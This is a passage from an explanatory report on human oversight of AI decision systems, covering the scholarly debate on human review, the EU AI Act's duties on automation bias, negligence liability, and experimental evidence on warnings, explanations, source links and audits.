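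They want lawmakers to specify the human's role. Possible roles include correcting errors, justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person affected, taking responsibility, and slowing the process down. A reviewer who never speaks to the warehouse workers might catch a mistake in the data, but she does little to protect their dignity. If her role is to take responsibility, she needs enough power over the process for that to be fair.

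Crootof and colleagues argue that once lawmakers have chosen a role for the human, they should regulate the whole system around it, including the design of the technology and the organisation in which people work. They cite the regulation of railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models, and the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act as an example of what to avoid. Regulating the whole system is probably the most practical of the proposals, but it is also expensive. A company that gave its reviewer 15 minutes per case would need 250 hours of her time a year instead of less than six.

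Orly Lobel argues in *Automation Rights* (2024) that lawmakers judge AI by its failures without comparing it with people. Where software does better, she would let people demand it, and she would sometimes prohibit human intervention. Her clearest example is from aviation, where aircraft in certain airspace may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if they are on autopilot, because pilots do not hold altitude as precisely. She also supports Newsom's 2023 veto of a bill that would have required a human safety driver in self-driving trucks.

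Adding a human reviewer can make results worse. Suppose the warehouse software is wrong in 20 of its 1,000 recommendations to fire a worker. A reviewer who catches ten of these errors but wrongly rejects 2% of the 980 correct recommendations removes ten errors and adds about 20. Whether the outcome is worse overall also depends on how much harm each error does, since a wrong approval makes someone lose their job and a wrong rejection leaves the company with a slow worker.

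Lobel's examples are also less alike than she suggests. Everyone agrees on what it means for an aircraft to hold its altitude, and instruments can measure it, but people disagree about whether a slow worker deserves another chance, so it is harder to say that software decides this better. Another of her examples, a study of tools for child welfare investigations, found that the software improved the work of human caseworkers, which is a good reason to give them the software but not to remove them.

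### Evidence that could settle the dispute

Much of this disagreement is about facts that a large employer or agency could test. It could randomly assign cases to software alone, software with a quick human review, software with a well-supported human review, or a human without software. Well-supported reviewers would have enough time, access to independent evidence and no penalty for disagreeing. Researchers would add fictitious cases with known errors, and a panel that had not seen the software's output would judge a sample of the real cases.

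| View | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Ruschemeier and Hondrich | Decisions after a human review hardly differ from those of the software alone |
| Green | Even supported reviewers miss most serious errors, and agencies with oversight rules adopt worse tools |
| Crootof and colleagues | Supported reviewers do much better than both hurried reviewers and the software alone |
| Lobel | The software alone does better than any arrangement with a human |

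Testing the second half of Green's prediction needs a different study, because an experiment inside one agency cannot show why agencies buy software. Researchers could compare the accuracy of tools that agencies adopted under rules requiring human review with the accuracy of tools they adopted under rules requiring proof of accuracy first.

The results would probably vary with the task, so Lobel could be right about altitude control but wrong about asylum decisions. Lobel lists six points on which to compare humans and machines: performance, access, how well each can explain itself, how easily others can detect its failures, its prospects of improving, and who is liable. An arrangement could do well on performance and badly on the other five. For example, software might make half as many errors as a caseworker, but make them all against applicants from one country.

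Even perfect data would not settle all of the dispute. Lobel cites experiments in which patients were willing to accept worse health care to have a human decide, and she treats this as an irrational fear that the law should not encourage. Someone who thinks people are entitled to have another person consider their case would read the same experiments as evidence of what patients value.

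## The EU duty to guard against automation bias, and what reduces it

The EU AI Act became law in 2024. Crootof and colleagues had used its 2021 draft as an example of what to avoid. Article 14 requires companies that supply certain AI systems to help the people who oversee those systems "remain aware" of automation bias. This duty does not apply yet. Trials suggest that awareness alone does little to help people tell right outputs from wrong ones.

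### Who owes which duty

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system, from the deployer, which uses it. If a benefits office in the EU bought its fraud-detection software from a company, the company would be the provider and the office the deployer. The duties described here apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as public services, credit scoring, education and asylum.

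Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must also supply the system in a way that enables those people to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
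- override the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The provider owes all of this only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when an Annex III system helps make decisions about them.

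Neither article places a duty on the person doing the overseeing. An official who signs a refusal without opening the file does not herself break Article 14, though she may break her employer's rules or make the refusal unlawful on other grounds.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes some uses of face recognition. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt police, border and asylum authorities if they consider the requirement disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police from making a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a face search of recorded footage. This rule might not have prevented an arrest like Robert Williams's, because the Detroit police also had a contractor's identification of him from a line-up.

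The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026. Shortly before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late.

| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| New systems in Annex III areas | 2 December 2027 |
| New high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use on those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
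| Systems already in use, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefits office that introduced its software in 2026 could therefore have until August 2030 to comply. The same amendment weakened a general duty on AI training. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures that support their staff in learning about AI, rather than ensure that staff understand it well enough.

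### What "remain aware" asks for

In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write that, to their knowledge, Article 14 is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias. They found almost nothing in its drafting history to explain why it names only automation bias. A provider can comply without mentioning algorithm aversion or confirmation bias, which Cooke thought had influenced West Midlands Police.

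Because the EU duty names only automation bias, it could push people towards the opposite mistake of wrongly rejecting an AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislature may regard this mistake as less serious than wrongly following the output, because rejection keeps the decision with a human. Providers might then design systems that encourage people to reject too many outputs. This would harm the deployer and the people affected, for example when an official distrusts a correct finding that a claimant qualifies for help.

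It is also unclear who is responsible for guarding against automation bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's office, and its causes include tiredness, workload, training and the social environment. The provider controls the design of the screen and the instructions but not officials' workload, yet only the provider's duty mentions automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should include awareness of the bias, so that deployers must also act on the causes they control. That reading is sensible, but the text does not state it explicitly.

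Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider cannot comply with just one sentence in the manual, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not make oversight effective. A breach of the provider's duty can lead to a substantial fine, but an authority would have trouble proving the breach. Although courts establish states of mind in other cases, such as intent in criminal trials, a single decision rarely shows that someone was biased, and recreating the office as an experiment would usually cost too much. Standard tests may not help either, because psychologists still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias, the Implicit Association Test, predicts behaviour.

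The authority would often also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which hiring software is supposed to select women at a rate at least 80% of that for men. It recommends three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, a ratio of 75%. A reviewer approves the list. She may have deferred to the software, or she may have judged the ratio weak evidence of discrimination because inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The provider's threshold also does not determine what counts as discrimination in law.

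Some systems may fall outside the duty. Before launch, a provider can itself classify an Annex III system as not high-risk if, for example, the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. An official may later defer to the output and let it replace her assessment, but Article 14 would still not apply. Even where Article 14 applies, complying with it does not stop a decision from counting as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR.

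Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to the current state of research, so that the measures expected of companies would change with the evidence.

### What an organisation owes when its staff rely on AI

Research on automation bias can already be relevant in negligence law. *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions* (Mayrhofer, 2025) examines, mainly under German law, what a business owes to people harmed by decisions its staff make with AI. The business must carefully select, instruct and supervise its staff, take similar care over its AI systems, and coordinate how the staff and the systems work together.

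German courts require every measure that is both possible and reasonable. A measure is possible if expert knowledge offers a practical solution, so a court could ask what psychologists knew about over-reliance at the time. To decide what is reasonable, Mayrhofer starts from a formula by the American judge Learned Hand. Someone is negligent if they fail to take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the harm. Suppose a lender could spend €20,000 a year to give its reviewers more time, which would prevent 30 wrongful refusals that each cause €1,000 of harm. The precaution prevents €30,000 of harm, more than it costs, so the lender should take it. Mayrhofer adds that courts can expect more from large, wealthy businesses, and that human review prevents less harm when the reviewer judges a case much as the AI does.

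This makes it hard to blame only the individual reviewer. In Germany an employer is liable for damage done by its staff only if it was itself at fault, but the law presumes that it was. The warehouse company that gave its reviewer 20 seconds per dismissal could not rebut that presumption just by pointing to her signature. If it had given her enough time, training and information, and she ignored the evidence anyway, she alone could be liable. French law is stricter on employers. Mayrhofer's analysis covers businesses, and public authorities may face different rules.

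The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have helped people prove claims for damage caused by AI, but announced its withdrawal in February 2025. A recital suggested that the directive would not have covered cases in which a human considered an AI's advice before causing the damage, since victims could trace the damage to the human. Mayrhofer replies that victims can usually show what the human did, but struggle to show that someone breached a duty because they cannot see how the organisation arranged the work.

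### Warnings and training

A warning is the easiest way to make people aware of automation bias. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a randomised online trial in which 400 people answered logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated quantities from images. The trial tested three measures: a permanent warning about relying on the AI, highlighting of words the AI was unsure of, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each measure reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not make people better at relying on the AI only when it was right. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on it badly.

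A warning is easy to display, but it can lead people to reject correct outputs. In the benefits office with 10,000 claims a year, software that gets 1% of them wrong makes 100 errors. If a warning helps officials catch 20 more of those errors but also makes them reject an extra 0.5% of the 9,900 correct outputs, it adds about 50 wrong decisions while preventing only 20.

Training takes more time and has had mixed results. In Skitka's flight simulation, students who learned about the two kinds of automation error followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many unannounced events. The 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial each had 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat.

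Trainers can also let people experience the system's failures. *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, reports a laboratory experiment with 24 participants. Those who had encountered wrong diagnoses from the system in training later checked it more thoroughly, though still not completely. Early errors did not make Beck and colleagues' annotators more accurate, but they were not being trained and had not been told which answers were wrong.

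Mayrhofer points out that seeing failures can also lead to algorithm aversion. Training may be safer if it shows where a system fails, not only that it fails, because an official who knows the software misreads corrected income returns can concentrate on those.

### Explanations

Article 14 requires providers to help people interpret an AI's output. Providers might do this with explanations, but these can make people trust wrong outputs as well as right ones.

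*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which some participants received AI advice with an explanation in ordinary language and others received the advice alone. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. That drop could easily be chance, since the margin of error includes both a fall to about 32% and a rise to about 44%.

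At these rates, if an AI gave 1,000 pieces of advice and 100 were wrong, explanations would lead people to follow about 42 more of the correct pieces and override about two fewer of the wrong ones. Their decisions would be better overall, but not because they were better at noticing errors. The paper warns against reading the result as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

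The effect also depends on who reads the explanation. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer.

| Explanation and reader | Switched to a right suggestion after answering wrongly | Switched to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, some experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
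| Bar chart, some experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People with no AI experience found the text almost equally convincing whether the AI was right or wrong. Those with experience were better at telling the two cases apart when they read text, but bar charts misled them more often than they helped. These are subgroup results, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but they suggest that a provider should test an explanation on the kind of people who will use it.

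*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research that may account for the mixed results, which found that explanations prevented people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions only if they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. "High risk because of undeclared income" sounds reasonable, but the official has to search the file to check it. If the explanation is "The employer's return of 3 March shows £400 more than the claim", she knows which document to open and may find the correction beside it. Explanations also take time to read in every case, including the great majority in which the AI is right.

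### Deciding before seeing the output

If officials form their own view first, they cannot use the AI's output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) discusses "cognitive forcing", a term for designs that make people think before they accept advice.

Mayrhofer bases this recommendation on an experiment that Jussupow and colleagues published in 2021, in which physicians diagnosed patients from radiological data. About 77% of diagnoses were right without AI advice, compared with 55% when the advice was wrong. Some physicians used the AI's answer as their starting point. Others, especially novices, doubted themselves when it disagreed with them. Even those who checked often looked for evidence about only one of the two answers. Physicians seemed to ignore wrong advice more often if they had already made their own assessment.

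Automation bias can persist even when people decide before seeing the AI's answer. The pathologists who estimated tumour cells and the cadets who identified aircraft gave their own answers first, and some still replaced a right answer with a wrong one. People can also keep a wrong first answer. In the experiment on explanations, participants with AI experience who read text kept their own wrong answer almost half the time when the AI was right.

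The biggest drawback is the extra time it takes. If Home Office caseworkers had to read the whole asylum interview and form a view before seeing the AI summary, the summary would save them little or no time.

An office could require a first opinion in a random tenth of cases and lose only about a tenth of the saving. This would do little for the other cases, but it would show how often officials abandon a correct judgement after seeing the output, which is otherwise very hard to find out.

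### Links to sources and second opinions

Links to sources make AI answers easier to verify. *Show me the evidence* (2026) distinguishes measures that help people understand the AI from those that make people consider the evidence for themselves. Links belong to the second group. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large controlled experiment and an accompanying think-aloud study on what makes people rely on a language model. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when these came with source citations or when the explanations contradicted themselves.

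In the earlier example, a £10 check is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong in more than 1.25% of cases. A link that takes the official straight to the right page might cut the cost to £2, which would make checking worthwhile at any error rate above 0.25%. As software improves, links therefore become more useful and slow checks become harder to justify.

Someone has to build the links and make sure they lead to the right passage. Links also cannot lead the official to something the AI left out, such as the police visit on page 28 of the asylum transcript. A citation that nobody opens can make a false statement look more trustworthy, as the invented court rulings did.

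A second AI system can also help people check the first one's advice. Mayrhofer describes a 2022 experiment by Liel and Zalmanson in which people picked which of three items was the same length as a fourth. They were right 98% of the time without advice, but followed wrong advice in about 27% of tasks when it supposedly came from an AI and 19% when it supposedly came from other people. They followed the wrong AI much less often if a second AI gave the right answer. An organisation has to pay for the second system, which may make the same mistakes as the first. When the two disagree, someone needs time to find out which is right.

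### Making people answerable for accuracy

People who expect to answer for their mistakes might check more carefully. In an experiment reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for the accuracy of their decisions or for their overall performance. But Mosier and colleagues had found no significant effect when they tried to make professional pilots feel more accountable, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference to Beck and colleagues' annotators. In Liel and Zalmanson's experiment, people seemed to do better when told that their work had an important purpose, such as making self-driving vehicles safer. Telling people this is easy to do, but officials who decide benefit claims already know that their work matters.

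How officials use the software depends heavily on what they are accountable for. Officials who have to justify every departure from the software, but never their agreement with it, protect themselves by agreeing. If they have to answer only for wrongly approving its output, they reject too much of it to protect themselves. To avoid both problems, managers would have to review a sample that includes both agreements and departures. Reviewing 200 decisions at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours.

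### Planting known errors

By planting known errors, an office can measure how often its officials catch them without having to decide later what the right answer was, at least for errors of fact. This would not help with Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, where people can reasonably disagree about whether the list was fair.

Suppose the benefits office plants 100 errors in a year and its officials catch 60. The true detection rate for errors of that kind is then probably between 50% and 69%, which is precise enough to compare two ways of working. The results are too imprecise to judge individual officials, because if 20 officials each receive five planted errors, one who catches three could have a true rate from 23% to 88%.

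Reviewing 100 extra cases at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours, and the office must also write realistic errors and make sure none of them affects a claimant. The test can distort its own results by changing how officials behave. In an office with 10,000 claims and 100 real errors, planting 100 more doubles the number of errors officials encounter. They may become more watchful during the test or start to reject correct outputs, so the office should count wrong rejections as well as missed errors.

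### What an auditor could learn from records

An auditor could check several of the AI Act's duties from documents or a short inspection. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them, such as confirming that an operator can take control of the system at any time.

| Duty | What an auditor could examine | What this would leave open |
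|---|---|---|
| Enable awareness of automation bias (provider) | The manual, the warnings and the screen design | Whether reviewers are aware of the bias |
| Allow people to override or stop the system (provider) | A test of the controls | Whether reviewers use them when they should |
| Assign competent, trained and supported people (deployer) | Appointments, training records and workloads | Whether the training worked |
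| Keep logs for six months (deployer) | The logs | What reviewers read, unless the system records it |
| Tell people about the AI (deployer) | Copies of the notices | Whether people understood them |
| Have two people confirm a biometric match (deployer) | Two entries with names and times | Whether the second person simply followed the first |

Even the easier duties need better evidence than some organisations keep. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organisations cite an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for a decision, but not whether that person has the training or time to make it.

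Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check decision times for signs of inattention. An official who decides 20 seconds after opening a 50-page transcript can't have read it, but 20 minutes with the file open doesn't prove a careful review, because she may have spent them on the telephone. A record of which documents she opened would be stronger evidence, but would also mean closer surveillance of staff.

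The six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for the people affected. The invented rulings in Susan Neill-Fraser's parole case came up in court only after 16 months of litigation. A deployer that kept its logs for only the minimum period could have deleted them by then.

An auditor cannot tell from documents whether reviewers are aware of automation bias or whether their oversight is effective, and would have to test how they respond to wrong outputs. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that future audits will range from simple checklists to tests of this kind. Laux and Ruschemeier call such testing a potential "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to require it for every high-risk system, given the cost. An authority could reserve it for systems whose errors are hard to reverse, such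 as those that help decide asylum claims.
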